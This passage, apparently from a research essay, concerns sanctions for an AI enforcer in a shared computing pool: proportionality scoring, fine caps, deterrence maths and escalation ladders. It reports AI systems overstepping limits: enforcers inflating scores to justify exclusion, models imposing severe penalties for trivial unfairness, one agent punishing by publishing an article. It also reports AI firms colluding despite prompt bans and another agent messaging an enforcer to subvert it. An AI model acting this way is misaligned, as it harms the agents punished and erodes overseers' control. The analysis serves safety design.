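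He draws his examples from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their business, and the health risks of smoking are serious, so the result is 1/4 and the duty is upheld. In a harder case, a lower court had ordered the satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer it had called a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". The constitutional judges regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. They considered the first insult moderate at most, because the magazine gave many people joke surnames of that kind, so the result was at least 4/2 = 2 and they overturned the damages for it. They considered the second insult a serious attack on the officer's dignity, so the result was 4/4 = 1 and they upheld the damages for it.

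In the computing pool, the right at stake is the agent's access, which really belongs to its operator, and the competing interest is everyone else's quota. This is an adaptation, since Alexy wrote about constitutional rights. A warning interferes lightly with the agent's access, a fine moderately and exclusion seriously. The overdraft of eight units is 0.8% of the day's supply, so the harm from leaving it unpunished looks light, and the first column of results applies.

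| Sanction | Interference with the agent | Result if the harm to the pool is light (1) | Moderate (2) | Serious (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exclusion | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With light harm, only the warning passes, and only as a tie. If the enforcer raises the harm by one grade, the fine drops from 2 to 1 and becomes available. Raising it by another grade does the same for exclusion. Sometimes the higher harm score is fair, for instance if the pool was full that day and the 8 units delayed another agent's job. But with the same meter reading of 108, the enforcer could also reach "moderate" by reasoning that small thefts erode trust, and "serious" by reasoning that the pool would collapse if everybody did this.

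Ties make this worse. If every tie went to the accused, the enforcer could not even give a warning for a small overdraft, or exclude anyone for the most serious breach. Ties therefore have to go to the enforcer, so a single inflated score is enough to permit the next sanction up.

Alexy's full formula includes a safeguard against weak evidence:

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The W terms on the right represent how much each principle matters in general. The right to life, for example, matters more than freedom of action. These terms cancel out when the two principles matter equally. The R terms measure how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are, with 1 for certain, 1/2 for plausible and 1/4 for not evidently false. Suppose the harm to the pool is moderate but the evidence is only plausible, perhaps because a quarter of the enforcer's flags are false. The fine then scores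 (2 × 1) / (2 × 1/2) = 2 and fails, just as it would if the evidence were certain but the harm were one grade less serious.

The reliability terms also make the verdict depend on the choice of numbers. In the short formula, a designer could replace 1, 2, 4 with 1, 2, 3 without changing any verdict, because only the order counts. In the full formula, a fine for a serious breach on plausible evidence scores 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1 with Alexy's numbers and passes, but scores 2 / (3 × 1/2) = 1.33 with the alternative numbers and fails.

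Alexy chose doubling because he thinks that rights become increasingly resistant to interference as it grows. On a finer nine-grade version, from 1 to 256, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street scores 256. He admits that nobody can measure these things on a continuous scale and that the numbers only illustrate the structure of the judgment. The legal scholar Thomas Riehm objects that the way Alexy builds the scale isn't transparent. The problem is more serious for software, because a program will treat a value like 1.33 as a real measurement when it acts.

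### Whether the two sides share a scale

A more basic objection is that the things being balanced can't be measured against each other. In 1988 the American judge Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Stavros Tsakyrakis argued at length in *Proportionality* (2009) that balancing requires a common unit, which rights and public interests don't have, and that judges who talk of weights hide a moral argument they ought to make openly. Madhav Khosla, who published a reply, writes in *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review* (Law and Other Things) that Tsakyrakis considers the test an illusory attempt to make rulings on rights objective.

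Camille Hanson's case shows why the objection has force. It required weighing her livelihood against other users' protection from fraud. An enforcer could score both as serious and report a tie, but it would be hard to say what both had in equal amounts.

Alexy had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He accepts that an insult and a payment of 12,000 marks have less in common than apples and oranges, but says a court compares only how much each matters under the constitution, which requires just a shared standpoint and a rough scale. People who disagree about what the constitution requires are still disagreeing about the same thing. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, in *Proportionality—a benefit to human rights?* (2012), also reject the objection. They defend a mixed view in which rights have some power to override other interests but are still weighed against them. *Los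 límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte* argues that one reworked version of the formula revives the objection in full.

Alexy's reply seems right, but it depends on the shared standpoint, and he concedes that values become incomparable as soon as people give that standpoint up. The computing pool can have one if its members agree in writing what the pool is for, and it helps that both sides of a dispute can be measured in units and credits. A platform with billions of users in countries with different constitutions is in a much weaker position. Even a perfectly good standpoint only makes it possible to argue about the grades, and the enforcer still has to grade well.

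### How consistently models rate gravity

The evidence on ranking is fairly encouraging. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) had six models choose whether to report crimes that ranged from minor to critical. Unlike the models in Liu and colleagues' game, all six reported more often as the crime got worse. They also reported less often when the offender was a friend or relative, as people do. The two studies' results may differ because the gap between a minor and a critical crime is much larger than the gap between 16 points and 20.

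*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) used a five-level scale from extreme harm to exceptional virtue. Of 20 reference acts, 18 had the same label as the median rating from three human raters. But only two of the five levels cover wrongdoing, so this agreement falls far short of showing that a model can distinguish an overdraft of 8 units from one of 30.

Models' sentences also compare well with judges' sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gave two fictional cases, involving rape and violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats closeness to that average as a measure of accuracy, which is generous, because any adviser who reliably gives a middling answer will score well. *Comparing AI and Human judges*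 (2026) used real cases and found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were similar in severity. The results were also consistent between runs and between models.

This may not carry over to a setting with no established penalties. Courts publish their sentences, so a model may have learned roughly what sentence a robbery usually gets, but a new computing pool has no past penalties for overdrafts to learn from. Models might then differ widely in severity, as they do when marking essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), pairs of trained human raters differed in average severity by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the spread between the most lenient and the harshest model on the same essays was 15% to 33%. A correlation doesn't reveal this, since a model can put every essay in the right order (von Hirsch's ordinal part) and still mark all of them far too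 low (the cardinal part).

Running the same model several times is a poor check on its judgment. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in German public administration, three models scored the same answers, and the scores differed two to four times as much between models as between repeated runs of one model.

Irrelevant details can also change the score. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models as judges, with the randomness setting at zero, and found an average inconsistency of over 15% and significant bias in 14 of them. Procedural details, as well as personal characteristics, swayed some models. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ ones, and changing the prompt reduced the gap but didn't close it. So a model that always gives the same sentence for the same file can still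 give a different one when an irrelevant detail changes.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compares how 26 models and 500 people answered 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. The models' answers broadly tracked people's, but were more uniform and tended to favour the government and corporations. The models had to answer with a bare number, so they might do better if they could reason first. Still, this bias is especially relevant to enforcement because AI enforcers usually act for a company or a public body, and a small bias towards that side in every case would add up.

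### A model that scores its own case

The practical objection to this procedure is that the enforcer assigns the scores itself. If it favours exclusion, it can call the breach serious, declare every milder sanction ineffective and write a well-organised opinion in support. Human judges face the same complaint. Terry, in *Section 1*, calls the *Oakes* test "malleable even manipulable". Barak describes an Israeli law that barred citizens' spouses from the West Bank and Gaza from entering the country. Five of eleven judges found that it failed the balancing step, five found that it passed, and the eleventh thought it had already failed at necessity.

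Judges apply the proportionality test to decisions that somebody else has made. The Israel Democracy Institute makes this point about human officials, and doubts that they should apply the test in the same way as the courts that review them. An AI enforcer that runs the test's four steps before banning an agent is in the official's position. If it then cites the result as proof that the ban was proportionate, it is relying on its own judgment, which nobody else has reviewed.

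The closest study of a model applying the test suggests that a model can get the form right more easily than it can judge well. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Proportionality is part of the last question. Three law students compared the model's reasoning on 22 cases with the court's.

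Even without instructions about the steps, the model included 96% of them. A prompt written by an expert raised that to nearly 100% and raised the students' rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but it didn't improve accuracy. With the expert prompt, the model predicted the court's ruling in 77% of cases, exactly what it would have scored by answering "violation" every time. The correlation between an answer's thoroughness and its correctness was 0.08. The students rated the model lowest on the necessity step.

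In one of the cases, Turkish prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted this because staff couldn't realistically check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, a problem that officially published books don't pose. The model's proportionality analysis omitted this reason and scored 2 out of 5. An AI enforcer will often need this sort of practical knowledge to judge whether a milder sanction would work.

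The sample is small and covers one model and one right. The model also tended to find that the state had gone too far, the opposite of the tendency in Patel and colleagues' study, so a designer can't assume that errors always run in the same direction. A more serious concern is that much of GPT-5.4's reasoning was hidden, and the reasons it gave may not be the ones that produced its answer. Reading an enforcer's opinions may therefore not be enough to audit it.

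Raina and colleagues also had three other leading models grade the reasoning. These graders agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. This may be partly because the students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, which leaves little variation to correlate with. None of these studies had a model apply the four steps to a sanction it was about to impose, so they don't measure how far a model would skew the scores in its own favour.

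A designer can take some of the scoring away from the enforcer. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes case-by-case balancing from "definitional" balancing, where the decision-maker also sets a rule for when the same solution will apply in future. The pool's members could decide in advance that an overdraft below 10% of quota on a day with spare capacity is light, and that a fine is a moderate interference. The enforcer would then only need to read the meter and check the capacity. This makes decisions somewhat less fair in unusual cases, which is why Canadian courts warn against applying the *Oakes* test mechanically. An agent that overdrew by 12% to finish a medical job would need a way to ask for an exception.

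It also makes sense to put more weight on necessity than on balancing. *Necessity or Balancing* found in an experiment that people protected rights more in policy decisions when they applied the necessity test than when they weighed benefits against harms. Language models may not respond the same way, but necessity has another advantage with software. An agent's operator can check the log to test a claim that warnings don't work on that agent, but would find it hard to refute an opinion that a breach was "serious".

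## Severity caps: setting the most an enforcer may do

A severity cap limits the punishment an enforcer can impose, however serious it judges the violation to be. Choosing the cap is hard. If it is too low, agents can gain from breaking the rule even when they are punished, and if it is too high, it does little to protect agents that the enforcer punishes by mistake.

### What a cap limits

A cap can limit a sanction's size, its duration and how much of the party's activity it affects, and can restrict sanctions that can't be undone. The members of the computing pool might allow fines of up to 100 credits and suspensions of up to a day, confine every sanction to the pool so that the operator's other agents can keep working, and forbid the enforcer to delete anything. If they capped only fines, the enforcer could still suspend an agent for a year. Even a one-day suspension can do lasting harm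 if the enforcer wipes the agent's stored work. Irreversible sanctions need the strictest limit, because a reviewer can later refund a fine but can't restore deleted data. Some laws also require a human to decide on certain sanctions.

A single cap is not enough, because the sanctions available for AI systems are too different in kind to fit on one scale of severity. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes penalties that lower the reward a learning agent trains on, or the trust score that decides which jobs it gets. An enforcer can also take away abilities, such as a communication channel, shared memory or the right to call certain tools. Or it can restrict participation by confining the agent to low-value dealings, removing it for a fixed period or barring it permanently.

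No fixed rule can convert one of these sanctions into another, because the severity of each depends on the agent. A lower reward changes the behaviour of an agent that is still learning, but it doesn't affect a language model that has finished training unless the score has some further consequence. Losing web access would cripple an agent that compares prices but hardly affect one that sorts files.

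The obvious solution is to express every penalty in money. The economist Gary Becker did this for human punishments in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. A prison term costs offenders their lost earnings plus the value they place on freedom, so the same term costs more for someone who could earn more outside. Similarly, a one-day suspension might cost an agent with a deadline 500 credits' worth of work and cost an idle agent nothing.

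Permanent exclusion is the hardest penalty to place on a common scale. Idowu and colleagues point out that an operator can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a banned agent may be back within the hour under another name. The same ban could be ruinous for an agent with a long record and regular customers. The pool's members would do better to set separate caps in units they can measure, such as credits, hours and named tools, and to use a common scale only for rough comparison. The calculations below are in credits.

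### The least that deters

Suppose an agent cares only about credits. Overdrawing its quota brings it 20 credits for certain and costs it a sanction S with probability p, the detection probability. On average it makes 20 − pS, so overdrawing doesn't pay if

pS ≥ 20, or S ≥ 20/p.

The sanction has to be at least 40 credits if the detection probability is 0.5, and at least 200 if it is 0.1. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) use the same condition for AI-run firms that might collude, and count both fines and the expected loss from suspension in the sanction S.

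The inequality assumes that an agent considers only whether the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking a rule. This is a sensible worst case for a program built to maximise profit, but most irrigators in Castellón complied even though their fines were far below the level the inequality requires.

Only the product of p and S matters here, so a designer could halve the chance of detection, double the fine and deter exactly as much. Becker reasoned that catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, society therefore loses least by letting detection fall towards zero and raising the penalty to match. The argument is stronger if they dislike risk, because a small chance of a huge fine deters them more than its average cost would suggest. It fails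 if they like risk, and Becker thought the American evidence on serious crimes pointed to such offenders, who respond more to the odds of conviction than to the size of the penalty.

He also suggested that judges or juries might refuse to convict when penalties are very severe. An AI enforcer may not have that reluctance. In Liu and colleagues' game, the models readily took away everything an allocator had earned over a single point of unfairness.

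Software also weakens the case for rare, heavy penalties by making detection cheap. Becker wanted to save money on detection, but a program can check every line of a usage log for little more than it costs to check one line in ten.

George Stigler accepted Becker's arithmetic but not his conclusion. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a 1970 article, Stigler (1974) calculates that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as losing $100 for certain. But offenders also choose how large an offence to commit. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, "he had just as well take $5,000". Heavy penalties for small offences leave no harsher penalty to deter large ones, a problem economists discuss as marginal deterrence.

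Suppose that overdrawing by 8 units earns an agent 20 credits and overdrawing by 80 earns it 200. If the enforcer detects half of all overdrafts, a flat sanction of 300 credits costs the agent 150 per overdraft on average. The agent then loses an average of 130 credits by overdrawing 8 units but gains 50 by overdrawing 80. The enforcer could deter both, and punish the small overdraft less severely, by charging 40 credits for the small one and 400 for the large one.

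A single cap for every breach can also favour the worst offenders. With a cap of 100 credits and a 0.5 chance of detection, the expected penalty never exceeds 50 credits, which equals the gain from overdrawing 20 units. Each further unit adds to the gain without raising the expected penalty. The members could set a higher cap for graver breaches, or they could prevent large overdrafts by having the meter cut an agent off at 120 units.

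### The most that error allows

The deterrence inequality sets a minimum fine but no maximum, so on Becker's argument alone the fine could rise without limit. One good reason to cap it is that some of the agents fined did nothing wrong.

The pool's false positive rate is 0.02 a day, so if every flag brings a sanction of S credits, a compliant agent loses an average of 0.02 × S credits a day. That is 0.8 credits with a sanction of 40 and 4 credits with a sanction of 200. Over 30 days, an agent that never overdraws loses an average of 120 credits under the heavier sanction, as much as it could have made from six overdrafts. If the members decide that a compliant agent should lose no more than an average of 2 credits a day to mistakes, the cap on S is 2/0.02 = 100 credits.

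False flags also raise the floor. Stigler observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces what a person gains by staying innocent. A compliant agent in the pool already expects to lose 0.02 × S, so overdrawing is unprofitable only if the *extra* risk outweighs the gain:

(p − 0.02) × S ≥ 20.

| Detection probability | Smallest sanction that deters, ignoring false flags | Same, allowing for false flags | Average wrongful loss per compliant agent per day, at the smaller sanction |
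|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 41.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 111 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 250 | 4 |

When detection is 0.1, the floor is twice the cap. Raising the cap would make up for the enforcer's poor detection by imposing larger penalties on compliant agents that are wrongly flagged. If the cap stays at 100, detection has to rise to at least 0.2, or 0.22 once false flags are included. Otherwise the members have to make overdrafts less profitable or accept some of them.

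If the pool raises detection and lowers the fine to match, compliant agents lose less on average only if the false positive rate rises proportionally less than the detection rate. When f is the false positive rate, p is the detection rate and the fine is the smallest that deters, the average wrongful loss is f × 20/p. Suppose the enforcer runs the same check twice as often, and both rates double. Detection goes from 0.1 to 0.2, false positives go from 0.02 to 0.04, and the fine can fall from 200 to 100. A compliant agent still loses 4 credits a day on average, in smaller and more frequent fines.

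Smaller mistakes are still preferable, because an agent with 150 credits survives a mistaken fine of 100 but not one of 200, and it has time to complain before the next one. But the average loss falls only if the enforcer gets better evidence, for example by checking whether a job's run time was misreported before it flags the overdraft.

A published formula tries to combine penalties and false alarms for networks of learning agents. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, has a supervisor reduce a culpable agent's reward by up to λ in each of H steps after an alarm, and gives the smallest adequate penalty as

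λ_min = (g_max + αH) / (H × η*).

Here g_max is the most a hostile agent can expect to gain per step, α is the false-alarm rate the designer allows, and η* is the largest share of rule-breaking steps the designer will tolerate in the long run. The result assumes that the network loses at most 20% of records and delays the rest by no more than three steps. It also assumes that each agent communicates with a limited number of others, that the agents change their behaviour less and less over time, and that the supervisor can spend more per step than a hostile agent can gain.

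The printed formula doesn't follow from the theorem behind it, which gives η* = αH / (λH − g_max), or, rearranged, λ = g_max/H + α/η*. With a gain of 20, five steps, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, the printed formula gives 40.5 and the rearranged one gives 4.5. The printed value is therefore higher than the minimum the theorem requires. But 4.5 isn't safe, because the proof relies on the penalty in each step exceeding the gain in that step, which is 20 credits here. Neither formula guarantees this for all values. Both also set only a lower limit on the penalty, so a designer would still need a separate reason to stop raising it. Alqithami does warn that large penalties could hit honest but erratic agents and make others too cautious.

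In Alqithami's simulations of 50 agents sharing a resource, reward penalties alone had almost no effect. The rate of greedy requests was 0.754 both without supervision and with penalties. It fell to 0.627 when the supervisor directly altered the offending agents' decision software, and to zero under a hard limit that made greedy requests impossible. The agents were small learning programs rather than language models, but the result challenges any scheme that relies on setting the right size of penalty.

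### Simulations of heavier and lighter fines

Other simulations have tested more directly whether punishment can be too strong. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) simulated players on a grid, each playing a public goods game in five overlapping groups. Cooperators paid 1 into the pot and defectors paid nothing. A third type also fined defectors, at some cost to itself. After each round, players tended to copy neighbours who had done better, so successful strategies spread.

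The effect of larger fines depended on who imposed them. When the punishers were cooperators, cooperation kept rising with the fine. At a punishment cost of 0.1, a fine of about 0.33 was enough to eliminate defectors, and heavier fines did no harm. The title's warning applies only to the version where the punishers were themselves defectors. In that version, cooperation rose with the fine, peaked, and then fell. Because these defectors fined one another as well as everyone else, very large fines eliminated them and left nobody to punish the remaining defectors. At a punishment cost of 0.01, this happened at a fine of about 3.9, and beyond that the population behaved as if there were no fines.

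This matters for AI agents that police each other while competing for the same resource. Li and Shirado's o1 agents, which often punished theft but mostly free-rode in their own groups, are fairly similar to the grid's punishing defectors. An enforcer that monitors the pool without using it can't incur its own fines, so that reason for moderation wouldn't apply.

*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) tests fines that vary with how many group members cooperate. In one version, some punishers doubled the fine, and their own cost, in groups where at least half the members cooperated. In another, they doubled it where cooperation was rare. Doubling in cooperative groups eliminated defectors at a basic fine about 15% lower. This supports targeting punishment well, but it is only weak support for mild punishment.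 In one setting the basic fine needed was about 0.46, so the doubled fine was about 0.92, and a cap just above the basic fine would have blocked the doubled fines that produced the result. The rule also fines two offenders differently for the same breach because of how their neighbours behave, which von Hirsch's ordinal proportionality would not permit.

Heavier penalties worked better still in a simulation of pricing programs by Chica and colleagues (2024), which Idowu and colleagues describe. The programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement between them. A penalty for pricing above the market average reduced this behavior, and very large penalties almost ended it.

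The main reason to cap severity is to limit the harm when an enforcer punishes the innocent. In the grid models, punishers never fine a cooperator by mistake, so heavier fines do the innocent no harm. If the models included such mistakes, the fines that worked best might well be lower, but neither study tests this.

### Caps in law

Legislators have faced the same problems, though they seldom explain their caps with an inequality. Article 83 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets two levels of maximum fine. Breaches of a company's organisational duties carry a maximum of €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights carry a maximum of €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. If linked operations break several provisions, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the gravest breach, so an authority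 can't get around the cap by dividing one case into many. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets three levels of maximum fines. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current text, which includes changes that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026).

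| Breach of the AI Act | Maximum fine for a large company (whichever is higher) | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-cap firms (the next size up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Whichever is lower | Whichever is higher |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | Whichever is lower | Whichever is lower |
| Misleading the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | Whichever is lower | Whichever is lower |

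Because the lower amount applies to start-ups, one with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €1.4 million for a prohibited use. Under the rule for large companies, which applies the higher amount, its maximum fine would be €35 million, nearly twice its annual turnover. The 2026 amendment extended this protection to small mid-cap firms, but not for prohibited uses, so a small mid-cap firm with a turnover of €100 million can still be fined up to €35 million for those.

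Turnover is a reasonable basis for a cap, even though the deterrence inequality has no term for the offender's wealth. A larger company can usually gain more from a breach, and a fine it would barely notice could put a small company out of business. The separate levels also preserve some marginal deterrence, because a company that has already broken a minor duty still risks a larger fine if it moves on to a prohibited use.

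These figures are ceilings, and Article 99 also lists what an authority should consider when it sets a fine below them, such as intention, harm, cooperation and any fine another authority has already imposed for the same conduct. An AI enforcer would need similar guidance, because a cap limits the harm it can do but doesn't make its fines proportionate. If it responds to small and large breaches alike, as several models did in the games, a cap of 100 credits could become the standard fine.

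American courts limit punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter, in relation to the harm done. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court reviewed an award of $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had handled a claim in bad faith. The Court found the punitive damages excessive and held that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. It set no rigid limit and accepted that a higher ratio might be justified where the injury is hard to detect.

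That exception is Becker's argument in legal form. A defendant who pays full compensation plus nine times as much pays ten times the harm. If the wrongdoer gained about as much as the victim lost, this deters only when at least one such wrong in ten leads to an award, because 0.1 × 10 = 1. Unlike a fixed sum, a cap set as a ratio rises with the seriousness of the breach, so large offences can still carry heavier penalties than small ones. But someone must measure the harm reliably, which is easier for 8 units of computing time than for a ruined reputation.

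### Instructions and permissions

The pool's members can write into the enforcer's prompt that it must never fine anyone more than 100 credits, but this works only if the model obeys every time, even when another agent sends it a message designed to make it disobey. Alternatively, they can give the enforcer no means of deleting data and have the payment system reject any fine above 100 credits, regardless of what the model decides.

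A limit on permissions still has to cover every route to a severe sanction. If the system checks each fine separately, the enforcer can impose three fines of 100 credits for the same overdraft, so the limit has to apply to the total for each incident and each period. The enforcer also shouldn't be able to pass a sanction to another agent with wider permissions. An enforcer with open internet access can punish in ways that no payment system controls, as MJ Rathbun did by publishing an article. A fixed limit also doesn't account for emergencies. If an agent is destroying other agents' data, the enforcer may need to pause it at once and refer any longer pause to someone with more authority.

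The closest evidence concerns rules for the agents that an institution governs, not rules for the enforcer. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had two AI-run firms choose repeatedly how much of two products to make. The firms could raise profits by dividing the market, with each taking one product. The researchers tested three arrangements in 90 runs each, with models including GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rule, in 44.4% when the prompt forbade collusion, and in 5.6% when a monitoring program could also impose warnings, escalating fines and suspensions. With GPT-5 Mini running both firms, the written ban coincided with slightly more collusion than no rule.

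This is good evidence against relying on a written prohibition when breaking it is profitable. It is weaker evidence about caps, because the successful arrangement punished firms after they colluded but left them able to collude. An AI enforcer may also have nothing to gain by exceeding its cap, and so might follow an instruction more faithfully than a profit-seeking firm would. Alqithami's hard limit is closer to a cap on permissions because it made the forbidden action impossible, but it too applied to the governed agents rather than the enforcer.

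The enforcement system in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment could impose only the sanctions that a public file had declared in advance, and only when the stated conditions held. It carried out 12 requests for suspension and refused 244 because the firms hadn't shown signs of coordination for long enough. But fixed code made those requests, not a language model, so the refusals don't show how often a model would try to exceed its permissions.

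No published experiment appears to have compared a cap stated in a language-model enforcer's prompt with the same cap built into its permissions, so the case for using permissions rests mainly on engineering sense. When the cap is built into permissions, the pool's payment system can also record each attempt it rejects, such as a fine of 300 credits, and a growing number of these records would be a warning to members that their enforcer's judgment is poor.

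## Escalation ladders: how an agent moves from warning to exclusion and back

An escalation ladder ties each sanction to the agent's record. This prevents an enforcer from imposing the maximum sanction on every flagged agent, which a cap alone would allow.

The idea of escalation ladders comes partly from Ostrom's graduated sanctions and partly from business regulation. In 1992, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite published *Responsive Regulation*, best known for its "enforcement pyramid". Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) gives a typical sequence. The regulator first explains what the rule is for, then sends warning letters or imposes civil penalties, and finally turns to criminal penalties or takes away the firm's licence.

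Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, wants regulators to try the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid until they fail. He also wants firms to know what is at the top, because they cooperate more readily over a warning letter when the regulator could clearly do worse. The pyramid therefore needs a "big stick" at its peak, and *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (Braithwaite, 2005) points out that big sticks are expensive for a government. In a computing pool, excluding an agent needs only a single command, so the enforcer has less reason to save exclusion for last. Braithwaite considers listening to the firm more fundamental than the pyramid, and designers could easily leave it out of enforcement software.

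### A ladder as a state machine

Software needs a more exact ladder than a regulator does. Programmers would write it as a state machine, which consists of states (the conditions an agent can be in) and rules for moving between them. The designer has to decide what triggers each move, how long a flag counts, when a sanction ends and how an agent gets back to good standing. The members of the computing pool might choose this ladder:

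| State | What happens to the agent | Next flag leads to | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good standing | It has its full quota | Warned | |
| Warned | The agent and its operator receive a notice | Fined | Good standing after 10 days without a flag |
| Fined | It pays 40 credits | Excluded | Good standing after 10 days without a flag |
| Excluded | It loses access for a day, or longer if the members agree | | Warned, once the operator has explained or fixed the cause |

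The agent that used 108 units would receive only a notice. If it overdrew again within ten days and the enforcer detected it, it would pay 40 credits. An agent returning from exclusion starts at Warned, so its next flag brings a fine rather than another warning.

This ladder counts flags and ignores how serious each breach was, although Ostrom's principle explicitly includes seriousness. The members could count an overdraft of 80 units as two flags, and let the enforcer move an agent that deletes other agents' data straight to Excluded. Idowu and colleagues suggest escalating when the evidence gets stronger, as well as when the agent repeats the offence. Weak flags might then never lead to more than a warning, however often they recurred.

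Agents may need to know another agent's status before they deal with it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes shared labels: normal, sandboxed (working with reduced permissions), quarantined (isolated after odd behaviour), policy-violation and under-review. An operator, a safety program or the agent itself may set the label. A pool that adopted these labels would have to stop an excluded agent from marking itself normal, and would still need its own rules for changing an agent's label.

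*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, where a ban was the only sanction, leaves the choice of others to future research.

### Grim trigger and the effect of mistakes

Grim trigger, a strategy from the theory of repeated games, is the opposite of an escalation ladder. A player using it cooperates until the other player defects once, then never cooperates again. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "completely unforgiving" and describes an alternative named Gradual, which punishes in proportion to the opponent's offences.

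Grim trigger works very well as long as nobody makes a mistake. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, give the condition under which it keeps two self-interested players honest:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here R is what each player earns per round when both cooperate, T is what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator, and P is what each earns when both defect. The discount factor δ measures how much a player values the next round compared with this one. The condition holds when players value the future enough that permanently losing cooperation outweighs the one-time gain from defecting.

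For example, suppose a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 8. Then R = 6, T = 8 and P = 0, so δ only has to be at least 0.25. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that gossip about each other, proves a matching result for a whole population of agents who take turns helping one another. Grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ is at least the points the helper loses divided by the points the recipient gains, which is again 2/8 = 0.25. The proof assumes that everybody sees every action correctly.

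Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied what people do when that assumption fails. They had 384 people play repeated games, including one with these payoffs. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, far above the 0.25 that grim trigger needs. But in the main versions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and the other player saw only the move actually played.

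If two players both used grim trigger, the chance that neither made an error in a given round would be (7/8)² ≈ 0.77. The first accidental defection would therefore end cooperation after about four rounds on average, in games that lasted about eight. But in the noisy games where cooperation could be profitable, players kept cooperating in 63–77% of rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections, and several of them then gave the partner another chance.

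The strategies that earned the most were also slow to punish. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, which succeeded. The players were people who punished by withdrawing cooperation rather than by imposing a fine, so the percentages don't carry over to an AI enforcer. The problem with grim trigger still applies, because it comes from the arithmetic of errors rather than from anything about people.

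In the computing pool, grim trigger would mean permanent exclusion at the first flag. With a false positive rate of 0.02 a day, a compliant agent has a 64% chance of at least one false flag in 50 days (1 − 0.98^50), but only an 8% chance of three or more (100% minus 36% for none, 37% for exactly one and 19% for exactly two). A pool that excludes agents at the third flag therefore wrongly excludes far fewer of them with the same detector.

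The drawback is that real offenders stay in the pool for longer. With a detection probability of 0.5, an agent that overdraws every day gets its first flag after 2 days on average and its third after 6. At 8 units a day, the pool loses 32 units over the four extra days, about 3% of one day's supply. That loss is worth accepting in most pools, but perhaps not in one where a single overdraft could wreck somebody's work. Such a pool would need the shortcut to exclusion for that kind of breach.

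False flags also make grim trigger a weaker deterrent. The threat is that an agent caught cheating loses its whole future in the pool, but a false flag would exclude a compliant agent after 50 days on average anyway. The agent therefore has less to lose by cheating than the formula implies.

### How long a flag should count

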